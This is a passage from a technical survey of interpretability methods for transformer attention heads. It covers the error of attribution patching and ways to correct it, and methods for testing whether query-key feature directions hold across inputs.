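| Model and task | Attribution patching | One correction | Five steps |
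|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, choosing between two names | 19.78% | 8.42% | 3.54% |
| GPT-2, choosing between two names | 18.07% | 12.00% | 2.97% |
| Pythia-410M, choosing between two names | 22.34% | 47.48% | 18.03% |
| Gemma-2-2B, completing facts | 51.71% | 43.16% | 40.66% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, completing facts | 53.19% | 50.50% | 48.69% |

On Llama-3.1-8B's name task, five steps removed 82 per cent of the error. On Pythia-410M, a single correction more than doubled the error because the patches were so large that the quadratic term overshot. Five steps brought the error slightly below its starting value.

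On the factual tasks, errors remained large even after five steps. For Gemma-2-2B, integrated gradients with ten points along each head's own patch left a similar error of 40.57 per cent. This method approaches the true effect as the number of points grows, so either ten points were too few or the error has a source other than curvature.

Patching a single sparse autoencoder feature is usually a much smaller change than patching a head's whole output, and the linear estimates were correspondingly more accurate. For about 2,500 active features in each of two layers of GPT-2 small, the estimated and true effects on the output had a correlation of at least 0.9996 before any correction. A correlation this high is still possible when weak features have large relative errors. One correction reduced the average absolute error by 81 to 86 per cent.

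Zhang and Wang also examined one badly ranked GPT-2 small head that detects repeated words. Its true effect was 0.765, the seventh largest among the model's 144 heads. Attribution patching estimated the effect at 0.174 and ranked the head 27th. The correction raised the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th. The head's reliability score was 1.32, so the method would have flagged it for checking.

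The score was less reliable across all 3,600 cases from Pythia-410M. A threshold of 0.3 flagged 89 per cent of the estimates that were off by more than half, but only 36 per cent of the flagged estimates were that far off. Excluding the quarter of cases with the smallest patches or the smallest effects made the score much more reliable. On GPT-2's name task, correcting only the heads with scores above 0.1 gave 97 per cent of the improvement from correcting every head, with 28 per cent of the computation.

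### Where the curvature comes from

Zhang and Wang found that the curvature of a neuron's activation function at the current input does not predict the approximation's error. If it did, analysts could estimate the error without a second backward pass through the network. The curvature of the model's output was 2 to 66 times as large as the neuron's own curvature, and the correlation between the two was 0.04. Corrections based on the neuron's own curvature had errors above 750 per cent, worse than no correction. Zhang and Wang conclude that most of the error comes from how the rest of the network responds to the patch.

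The test may be too strict. The local estimate, as written in the paper, leaves out how strongly the output depends on the neuron, and this omission alone would weaken the correlation. Other results in the paper suggest that the activation function does matter. In Pythia-410M, the median error was 35.2 per cent for patches to the inputs of neurons' activation functions and 4.3 per cent for patches to the outputs. Starting the linear estimate after the nonlinearity, as the exact-softmax repair also does, removed most of the error.

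How GIM, Edin and colleagues' method, compares with ordinary attribution patching also depends on what the analyst wants to estimate. On the measure for the five most important heads, GIM was significantly worse on 12 of 13 tasks. Its error on Llama-3.1-8B's name task was 30.56 per cent. But GIM is designed for finding circuits and for joint changes to several attention scores, whereas Zhang and Wang patched one head at a time, and they accept that their result doesn't count against GIM's intended use. In a smaller comparison in the same paper, on 20 prompts with Pythia-410M, GIM's error for attention heads was 2.6 per cent, against 4.4 per cent for attribution patching.

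### Learning the error from a sample

In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Wang and Minxing Zheng later proposed Guided-AP, a correction that takes less compute. On a single prompt, the errors for many components tend to have the same sign. Guided-AP patches a small sample of components, chosen from across the range of estimated effects, and calculates the median error. It then adds this median to the estimates for all components it has not patched. The remaining patches go to the components with the largest estimated effects.

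With 256 patches per layer, out of up to 14,336 neurons, Guided-AP reduced the average error on Gemma-2-9B by 17 to 26 per cent compared with using the same computing time only to check the largest estimates. The median used for the correction has to come from a representative sample. When the researchers calculated it from the components with the largest estimates instead, the correction increased the error in eight of nine settings.

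The method can also learn a correction for each component from earlier prompts and apply it to that component's average effect on new prompts. This cut the error by 75 to 79 per cent for factual completion but raised it by 52 per cent for the name task on Qwen2.5-7B, so the correction needs checking on some of the new prompts.

Errors in linear estimates of attention weights can share a sign because most positions in a long text have weights far below one half, where the logistic curve bends upwards. If features change at only one such position at a time, the actual change in its weight lies above the linear estimate whether the score rises or falls, unless it rises very far. The size of the error varies with the weight and the change in score, so applying the same correction to every estimate would be crude.

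### What carries over to attention

These studies measure errors only in the model's output. In their experiments, Zhang and Wang use "attention heads" to mean the vectors that heads write. Patching one of these vectors can change attention in later layers, but it doesn't change that head's own attention weights. A figure such as 19.78 per cent is therefore not an estimate of the error in a linear approximation of an attention weight.

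The formula for the quadratic term applies to any smooth target, including an attention weight. The finding about local curvature doesn't carry over in the same way, because the path from a feature at the head's input to the head's attention weights includes no later layers. All the curvature on that path comes from the normalisation, the query-key product and the softmax.

An analyst can also calculate those three operations exactly at little cost. Take key position A, where feature M contributes 1.2 to the score of 2 and feature N contributes 0.4. A's log-odds are 0.687. Subtracting each contribution and converting back to a weight gives the exact result of removing each feature, without running the model again:

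| Feature removed at A | Linear estimate of the fall | Actual fall | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| M | 0.267 | 0.291 | 0.374 |
| N | 0.089 | 0.094 | 0.571 |

If 80 features are active at a key position, the query-key attributions already supply each feature's contribution, and one calculation per feature gives the exact effect of removing it alone. Removing a feature at the query position requires new scores for all the key positions and one new softmax, which is still much less work than a forward pass. These calculations assume frozen normalisation, but recomputing it takes little more time.

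Gradients become useful when the change happens in an earlier layer, because finding the head's new input would require rerunning part of the model. To explain attention in this case, an analyst can use a gradient to estimate the change in the scores, then apply the softmax exactly. This reverses the order of the steps in Kramár and colleagues' repair.

This helps in the previous section's example, where an earlier head copies a word's property to B. The full gradient estimated that removing the word would lower B's weight by 0.259, but the weight actually fell by 0.138. The gradient of B's score predicts that the score will fall by 1.4, and applying the softmax to the new score lowers the weight by 0.171. The remaining error comes from the double counting in the earlier head, because an exact softmax corrects only the last nonlinearity on the route.

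### Choosing a slope, a sign or an exact recomputation

The choice depends on the target, the location of the feature and the size of the change the explanation is supposed to cover. For a single input, an analyst can proceed as follows:

1. **Fix the question.** Name the head, the two positions, the feature and the range of strengths, such as from the present strength down to zero. Decide whether the target is the score, the difference between two scores, or the weight.
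2. **Use a slope for scores where it is exact.** If the feature changes on only one side and the normalisation is frozen, the slope of a score or of a score difference holds at any distance. If the feature changes on both sides, add the squared term.
3. **Recompute weights at the head's own input.** The exact weight costs so little that there is seldom a reason to estimate it. Calculate it at both ends of the range and at a few strengths in between.
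4. **Give a slope for the weight only if it fits those values.** For a feature at one key position, the fraction |1 − 2w| × |c| / 2 is a quick first test. A result of 0.1 means that the slope will be off by roughly 10 per cent at the end of the range. If the error is larger than the explanation can tolerate, shorten the range or report the weights themselves.
5. **Give only a sign if the size varies too much but the direction does not.** For a feature at one key position with frozen normalisation, the sign of the score gain settles the direction for any step. For a feature at the query position, the recomputed weights have to show it, since a low reliability score can't rule out a reversal.
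6. **For changes in earlier layers, estimate first and then check.** Estimate the change in the scores with a gradient, apply the softmax exactly, and rank the features by the result. Then run the actual patch for the features with the largest estimates and for a sample of the others, because saturation and cancellation can hide large effects among the low estimates. If running the patches would take too long, use the multi-step correction on the features with high reliability scores.

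The sample in the last step also tests whether the estimates have the right sign. If the estimate for a feature is a small difference between large positive and negative contributions from different routes, the analyst needs to check its sign with an exact run before reporting it.

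## Does a direction found on one input hold on others?

Recomputing the softmax shows exactly how a feature moves attention on one text. To claim that a head attends to a feature in general, an analyst needs the direction to hold across many texts. The arithmetic of attention doesn't guarantee this, because how much a feature at a key position adds to the score depends on the query, which changes with the text.

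### How the query sets the direction

In an earlier example, the same feature at B had a score gain of −1 with the query vector (2, 2, 0, 0) and +0.5 with (3, 1, 0, 0).

Splitting the query vector into features shows where the sign comes from. With the normalisation frozen and the distance fixed, the gain of a feature with direction u at the key position is

g = g₀ + f₁c₁ + f₂c₂ + …,

where fᵢ is the strength of feature i at the query position, cᵢ = (W_Q dᵢ) · (W_K u) / √d is a constant for that pair of features, and g₀ covers the query's bias and error. If the bias contributes a large positive amount, the feature attracts attention on nearly every text, as "correct answer" features tend to do in some of Claude 3.5 Haiku's heads. If the constants have different signs, the direction depends on which features are active at the query position. In Haiku's discordance heads, for instance, banana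 features attract attention from "red" and repel it from "yellow".

Averaging over texts does not remove this dependence. Because the gain is linear in the query, the average gain over many texts equals the gain for the average query. For the two queries above, the average query is (2.5, 1.5, 0, 0) and its gain is −0.25, which is not the gain for either query.

Franco, Rohr and colleagues found a related change in GPT-2 small using ACC++, their method for finding the pieces of earlier layers' output that make a head attend to a position. They used sentences that name two people and then repeat one of the names. The same head copies the unrepeated name whether it came first or second. But the pieces at the query position that drove the head's attention in one order had a negative cosine similarity with those in the other order.

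When the right name came second, the head matched a feature labelled "second item in a parallel pair" at both positions. That feature can't identify a name that comes first, and when the right name came first, the head relied on more general cues about parallel structure. A language model wrote these labels, and Franco, Rohr and colleagues call them suggestive. The comparison also uses only one representative circuit for each name order.

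How widely an explanation applies may depend on the model. GPT-2 small's circuits fell into two groups by the order of the names, while Pythia-160M's circuits grouped by the wording of the sentence. In mGPT, a multilingual model, the circuits grouped first by name order and then by language.

### Counting how often the effect is positive

One way to summarise many inputs is to report the share on which a direction has a positive effect. Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke (2025), in *Integrating Attention into Explanation Frameworks for Language and Vision Transformers*, describe the standard procedure, which Kim and colleagues introduced in 2018:

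1. Collect examples that show a concept, such as stripes, and examples that do not.
2. Record the model's activations at one layer and train a linear classifier to separate the two sets.
3. Take the unit vector v perpendicular to the classifier's boundary. This is the concept activation vector.
4. For each example x in a class, such as zebras, calculate the directional derivative S(x) = ∇g(f(x)) · v. Here f(x) is the activation at that layer, and g computes the model's score for the class from it.
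5. Divide the number of examples with S(x) > 0 by the total number of examples.

The function g computes the class score. If it computed an attention weight instead, S(x) would be the sensitivity of that weight along the direction v, and the result would be the share of examples on which a small step along v raises the weight.

Eggen and colleagues' own version calculates a derivative for each token and weights it by attention:

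Sᵢ(x) = āᵢ [∇g(f(x))]ᵢ · v.

The factor āᵢ is the attention weight from the classification token to token i, averaged over the heads in the layer. The model uses the classification token's final vector to classify the input. The method then averages Sᵢ over the tokens and, as before, counts the examples whose result is positive. Attention determines how much each token contributes to this average, but the target is still the class score. Because the method averages before taking the sign, tokens with opposite effects can cancel out.

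Now apply the count to attention, using the feature at B and 100 texts with each of the two queries:

| Query vector | Texts | Score gain | Share positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1, 0, 0) | 100 | +0.5 | 100% |
| (2, 2, 0, 0) | 100 | −1 | 0% |
| All | 200 | −0.25 on average | 50% |

The feature has a consistent effect in each group, but its overall share is the same as for a feature whose sign varies at random. Eggen and colleagues train 50 concept vectors with different negative examples and test whether the average share differs from 50 per cent, the value they treat as no association. In this example, vectors close to the feature's direction would all give a share of about 50 per cent, so the test would miss a feature that moves attention on every text. Reporting the share separately for each kind of query would reveal the two groups.

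A share near 100 per cent can mislead too. If a head's queries all have a large component in common, most directions, even random ones, will have the same sign on nearly every text. An analyst can check for this by calculating the share for random directions. The share also doesn't depend on the size of the gain, so 0.001 counts as much as 1.

Eggen and colleagues found that the derivative for a concept in an image classifier can change sign from one picture to another. In one picture of a dalmatian, the visibly spotted regions had positive derivatives for the concept "dotted", but in another picture, at the same layer, some spotted regions had negative ones. They note that concept vectors are unstable and depend on the examples and on how the classifier is trained. A vector may also represent something that often appears with the concept, rather than the concept itself. It is hard to tell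 whether a sign change comes from these problems or from a real change in the model's response.

### Singular vectors of the query-key matrix

The matrices W_Q and W_K are the same for every text, so another approach is to look for directions in the weights themselves. Singular value decomposition writes their product as a sum of simple matrices:

W_QᵀW_K = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each term, called a mode, has a query-side direction uₙ, a key-side direction vₙ and a size σₙ. The query-side directions are all perpendicular to one another, and so are the key-side directions. A head has at most as many modes as its query vector has entries. The attention score becomes

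s = (1/√d) Σₙ σₙ (x_q · uₙ)(vₙ · x_k).

Pan, Philip and colleagues used this formula to study image models in *Dissecting Query-Key Interaction in Vision Transformers* (2024). They found that many modes paired recognisable things, such as two parts of an object or an object and its background. They also measured the cosine between uₙ and vₙ, which is high if a mode makes positions attend to similar positions. The average cosine was high in early layers and generally lower in deeper ones, although in some models it rose again near the final layer.

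The modes don't depend on the text, but the effect of moving along them does. Adding one unit of vₙ at the key position changes the score by σₙ(x_q · uₙ) / √d, which is negative whenever the query's component along uₙ is negative. *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (2026) compares a mode to a key and lock that determine whether an amount is added to the score, but the same mode can also subtract from it. Reversing both uₙ and vₙ leaves the matrix unchanged, so the sign of vₙ alone is arbitrary. A valid directional explanation therefore has to mention both vectors, for example by saying that attention rises along vₙ for queries with a positive component along uₙ.

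Singular vectors must be perpendicular but a model's features need not be, so these vectors might not match the features. Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026), in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, studied this in a small model whose features they could observe. The model stored 20 features in vectors of 10 entries and had one attention head, which they trained to attend when one chosen feature was at the query position and another was at the key position. After training, the head had one large mode, with uₙ along the first feature and vₙ along the second. When they used 100 features and gave the head 20 pairs to match, all 20 pairs aligned with modes. The features the head used had also become nearly perpendicular to the others.

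Franco, Loughridge and Crovella proved that, for one pair, the trained singular vector is proportional to Σ⁻¹x, where x is the feature's direction and Σ describes how all the features are spread. This vector points exactly along the feature if the features are spread evenly in all directions. Otherwise, it tilts away from directions that many features share. They also estimated how uneven the spread is in GPT-2 and reproduced that range in the small model. Even near the top of the range, the average cosine between singular vectors and features stayed above 0.75. At a cosine of 0.75, moving one unit along the singular vector means moving 0.75 units along the feature and 0.66 units perpendicular to it.

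Experiments on real language models tested alignment only indirectly, through one of its consequences. If a head attends to a position because of a few features, a few modes should account for most of that position's relative attention, which is its score minus the average score of the other positions. In the Pythia-160M heads examined, one to four modes were typically enough to reach the total. This concentration in a few modes appeared during training and disappeared when the singular vectors were rotated at random with the singular values unchanged.

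This result supports alignment, but the count can also look small because positive and negative terms cancel. Terms of 3, −1 and −1 add up to 1, so the first term alone exceeds the total even though the others matter. The largest contributions often came from the modes with the smallest σₙ, so an analyst can't find the important modes from the weights alone and has to run the model on some texts.

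ACC++ finds signals in each text by splitting the outputs of earlier components along a head's singular vectors. Most of these signals used a single singular direction. An automatic test classed 63 per cent of the signals as interpretable in GPT-2 small, 50 per cent in Pythia-160M and 31 per cent in Gemma-2 2B.

### Pairs of dictionary features, read from the weights

The constants for pairs of dictionary features also come from the weights. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* calculates them for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, using the features of one layer and the attention heads of the next. For each query feature, it applies a softmax across all possible key features, as if each feature were the only one at its position. A feature is a "query specialist" if, in at least one head, ten key features together receive more than 95 per cent of its simulated attention. It is a "key hub" if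 its ten strongest queries give it more than 25 per cent of their attention on average.

Real positions contain many features at once, but the simulation normalises each direction separately, which gives a single feature the length of a whole residual vector. With root-mean-square normalisation, this exaggerates the size of an interaction but keeps its sign. The formula also omits the distance between positions, although both models use rotary encoding and the sign can change with distance.

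Even a correct sign for the score can be misleading. The paper's totals of the average pair scores are negative for almost every layer of Llama 3.1 8B. The softmax responds only to differences between scores, so these negative totals don't mean that the features repel attention. In Gemma-2-9B, the totals are positive in the middle layers and negative in the early and late ones.

The paper also tested its predictions on attention in the running model. It removed each selected feature on the text where that feature was most active and compared the effect with that of removing another feature of similar size at the same position. The selected feature had the larger effect in 93 to 100 per cent of pairs for query specialists and 88 to 98 per cent for key hubs. The median ratio of the two effects ranged from 43 to 2,161 for query specialists and from 9 to 37 for key hubs. Some of these ratios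 may be high because the comparison feature had almost no effect. The test shows that the weights can identify features that matter to attention, but it compares only the sizes of effects, not whether their signs hold across texts.

### Contrasting matched and unmatched keys

Lee and colleagues start from a property that the analyst names in advance and look for the part of a head's query and key vectors that compares it. Their method, contrastive covariance, works as follows:

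1. Choose a property, such as the category of an item in a list, and collect query vectors that ask for different values of it.
2. For each query q, find a key vector k⁺ with the matching value and a key vector k⁻ with a different value. Keep other properties the same as far as possible.
3. Average the matrix qk⁺ᵀ over the matched pairs and qk⁻ᵀ over the unmatched pairs.
4. Subtract the second average from the first. Whatever does not depend on the match cancels.
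5. Apply singular value decomposition to the difference. Count how many singular values are needed to capture 99 per cent of its squared size. The corresponding vectors span the property's subspace (the set of directions that represent it) on the query side and the key side.

This can find a relationship that the share of positive signs misses. Suppose a property is +1 or −1 equally often. The query vector is (z, 1), where z is the value to match, and the key vector is (z′, 3), where z′ is the value at the key position. Without the division by √d, the score is zz′ + 3. Raising z′ raises the score when z is +1 and lowers it when z is −1, so the average gain is zero and the share of positive signs is 50 per cent.

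The average matrix has diagonal entries 1 and 3 for matched pairs and −1 and 3 for unmatched pairs, with zeros elsewhere. Subtracting the unmatched average from the matched one leaves a single non-zero entry, 2, in the first row and column. This shows that the head compares the first entries of the two vectors. The explanation is conditional on the query, since attention rises as the key's first entry moves towards the value that matches the query's.

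Lee and colleagues first tested the method on a single head trained to find the one item among 16 that matched a query on two hidden properties. The method recovered the number of dimensions of each property as long as both fitted into the head's query and key vectors without sharing dimensions. Otherwise, the head encoded them in overlapping directions and the method could not separate them.

To test the subspaces, they took the key vectors of the correct item and another item and swapped only the parts in those subspaces. Swapping the parts for both properties moved all the attention to the other item. Swapping parts in random subspaces of the same size moved much less attention.

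They then studied two kinds of heads in Llama 3.1 8B. The first kind attends to the items in a list that belong to a requested category, such as fruits. The matrix for each of five categories had one dimension. Swapping the parts of two keys that lie in these five dimensions moved far more attention from an item in the requested category to one outside it than a random swap did. Some attention stayed on the original item, which suggests that these heads also use other features.

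The model uses the second kind of head to answer questions about which box holds an object, after a text that lists nine objects and their boxes. One subspace represents the order of the object-box pairs and usually has two or three dimensions. Another represents the object's identity and usually has nine or ten. Swapping either part moved some of the attention, and swapping both moved most of it. Random swaps had a negligible effect.

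Lee and colleagues tested the order subspace with questions about objects they had not used as queries when they built it. This is direct evidence that the comparison carries over to new inputs, at least within one type of prompt. They also found such subspaces in Qwen 3 4B and repeated both sets of swaps there.

### How much of the score remains unexplained

Lee and colleagues also split each attention score into a part from order, a part from object identity and an unexplained remainder. They project the query vector onto the order subspace, project what is left onto the identity subspace, and keep the rest. The dot products of these three pieces with a key vector add up exactly to the score.

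They show these amounts token by token for an example text instead of calculating an average share. Part of the score in that example remains unexplained. Identity contributes more than order, although this may be because its subspace has more dimensions. The split also reveals errors that the attention weights can hide, such as an order signal that favours the wrong box.

If the subspaces overlap, the split of the score depends on which one comes first. Suppose the query and key vectors are both (1, 1), order lies along (1, 0) and identity lies along (0.6, 0.8). The score is 2 before dividing by √d.

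| First projection | Order | Identity | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order | 1.00 | 1.12 | −0.12 |
| Identity | 0.16 | 1.96 | −0.12 |

The unexplained part is the same in both splits, but order accounts for half the score in one and 8 per cent in the other. Lee and colleagues project onto the order subspace first because it is smaller. A small unexplained part doesn't guarantee that the named features explain the attention weights. If two positions have close scores, a small difference between their unexplained parts can determine which one receives more attention.

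### Learning the pairs without naming them

Contrastive covariance can find only the properties an analyst thinks to test. Several other methods learn pairs of query and key features from data. Lee and colleagues cite one from 2024 that first trains two dictionaries, one for queries and one for keys, to reproduce the head's attention pattern. The dictionaries can therefore leave out anything that doesn't affect attention. The method then trains a sparse mask that removes as many feature pairs as possible while preserving the pattern.

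*Progress on Attention* (Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) tries a stricter version called query-key diagonalisation, in which each query feature interacts with only one key feature. Training adds up the scores from all the pairs, applies the softmax and compares the result with the head's real attention pattern. If feature strengths can't be negative, each pair has a fixed sign by construction, so a pair that raises the score does so on every text where both features are active.

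The preliminary results were mixed. With one direction on each side of a pair, the researchers struggled to reproduce attention patterns accurately while keeping few features active. In almost every version, about 1,000 features accounted for nearly all of the reproduced attention. These features performed induction, for example on surnames or on words for compass directions. The other features were mostly inactive when the researchers studied one head at a time, and tended to cancel out when they studied several heads together.

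Jermyn and colleagues suspected that single directions are not enough and turned to pairs with several dimensions on each side. Lee and colleagues later found that object identity takes nine or ten dimensions, which fits this suspicion. The finding that most ACC++ signals use one singular direction is also compatible with it, because ACC++ explains why a head attended to one position in one text, while diagonalisation has to reproduce whole attention patterns on many texts.

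Parameter decomposition learns pairs of directions by splitting the weights instead of the activations. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) express each weight matrix as a sum of simple matrices, each of which reads one direction and writes another. Unlike singular vectors, these directions need not be perpendicular, and there can be more of them than the weight matrix has rows or columns. Training favours decompositions in which any given input needs only a few of the simple matrices, so that the others can be removed in any combination with little effect on the model's output.

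Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. The model's attention pieces typically span several heads. One query piece is active on some forms of verbs such as "to be" and interacts with two key pieces. The query piece and one of these key pieces together detect the word "it" followed by such a verb. A direction found in one head may therefore be part of a comparison that several heads perform together.

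*Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) uses parameter decomposition to study sentences with a repeated name. In a head that attends from the second "John" to the first, the pieces that contributed most were active mainly on "John", and removing them greatly reduced the attention. In another head, the important pair was a query piece for prepositions and a key piece for names and pronouns. The method found no piece specific to "Mary", even though the model has to copy that name.

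### What the interventions test

These methods have different requirements, and researchers have tested some more directly on attention than others. Removing a component shows that it matters on the texts tested, but not that it would push attention the same way for other queries. Swapping parts between two keys tests a more general rule, because the rule predicts where attention will go.

| Method | What it needs | What it leaves out | Test by intervention |
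|---|---|---|---|
| Share of positive signs | Examples with and without a concept | Size of the effect and differences between queries | None for the concept scores |
| Singular vectors | The head's weights, plus texts to show which modes matter | The meaning of each mode, and features that share one | ACC++ removes signals until the attention weight falls below a threshold |
| Feature pairs from the weights | A sparse autoencoder | Other features at the same position, and distance | Removing one feature and measuring the change in attention |
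| Contrastive covariance | A named property, with matched and unmatched keys | Properties that the analyst did not name | Swapping parts of two keys and measuring the shift in attention |
| Query-key diagonalisation | Training on the head's attention patterns | Much of the pattern, when each side has one direction and few features are active | Removing features and measuring the error in the reconstructed pattern |
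| Parameter decomposition | Training on the model's weights and many texts | Features with no piece of their own, such as "Mary" | Removing pieces and measuring attention between chosen positions |
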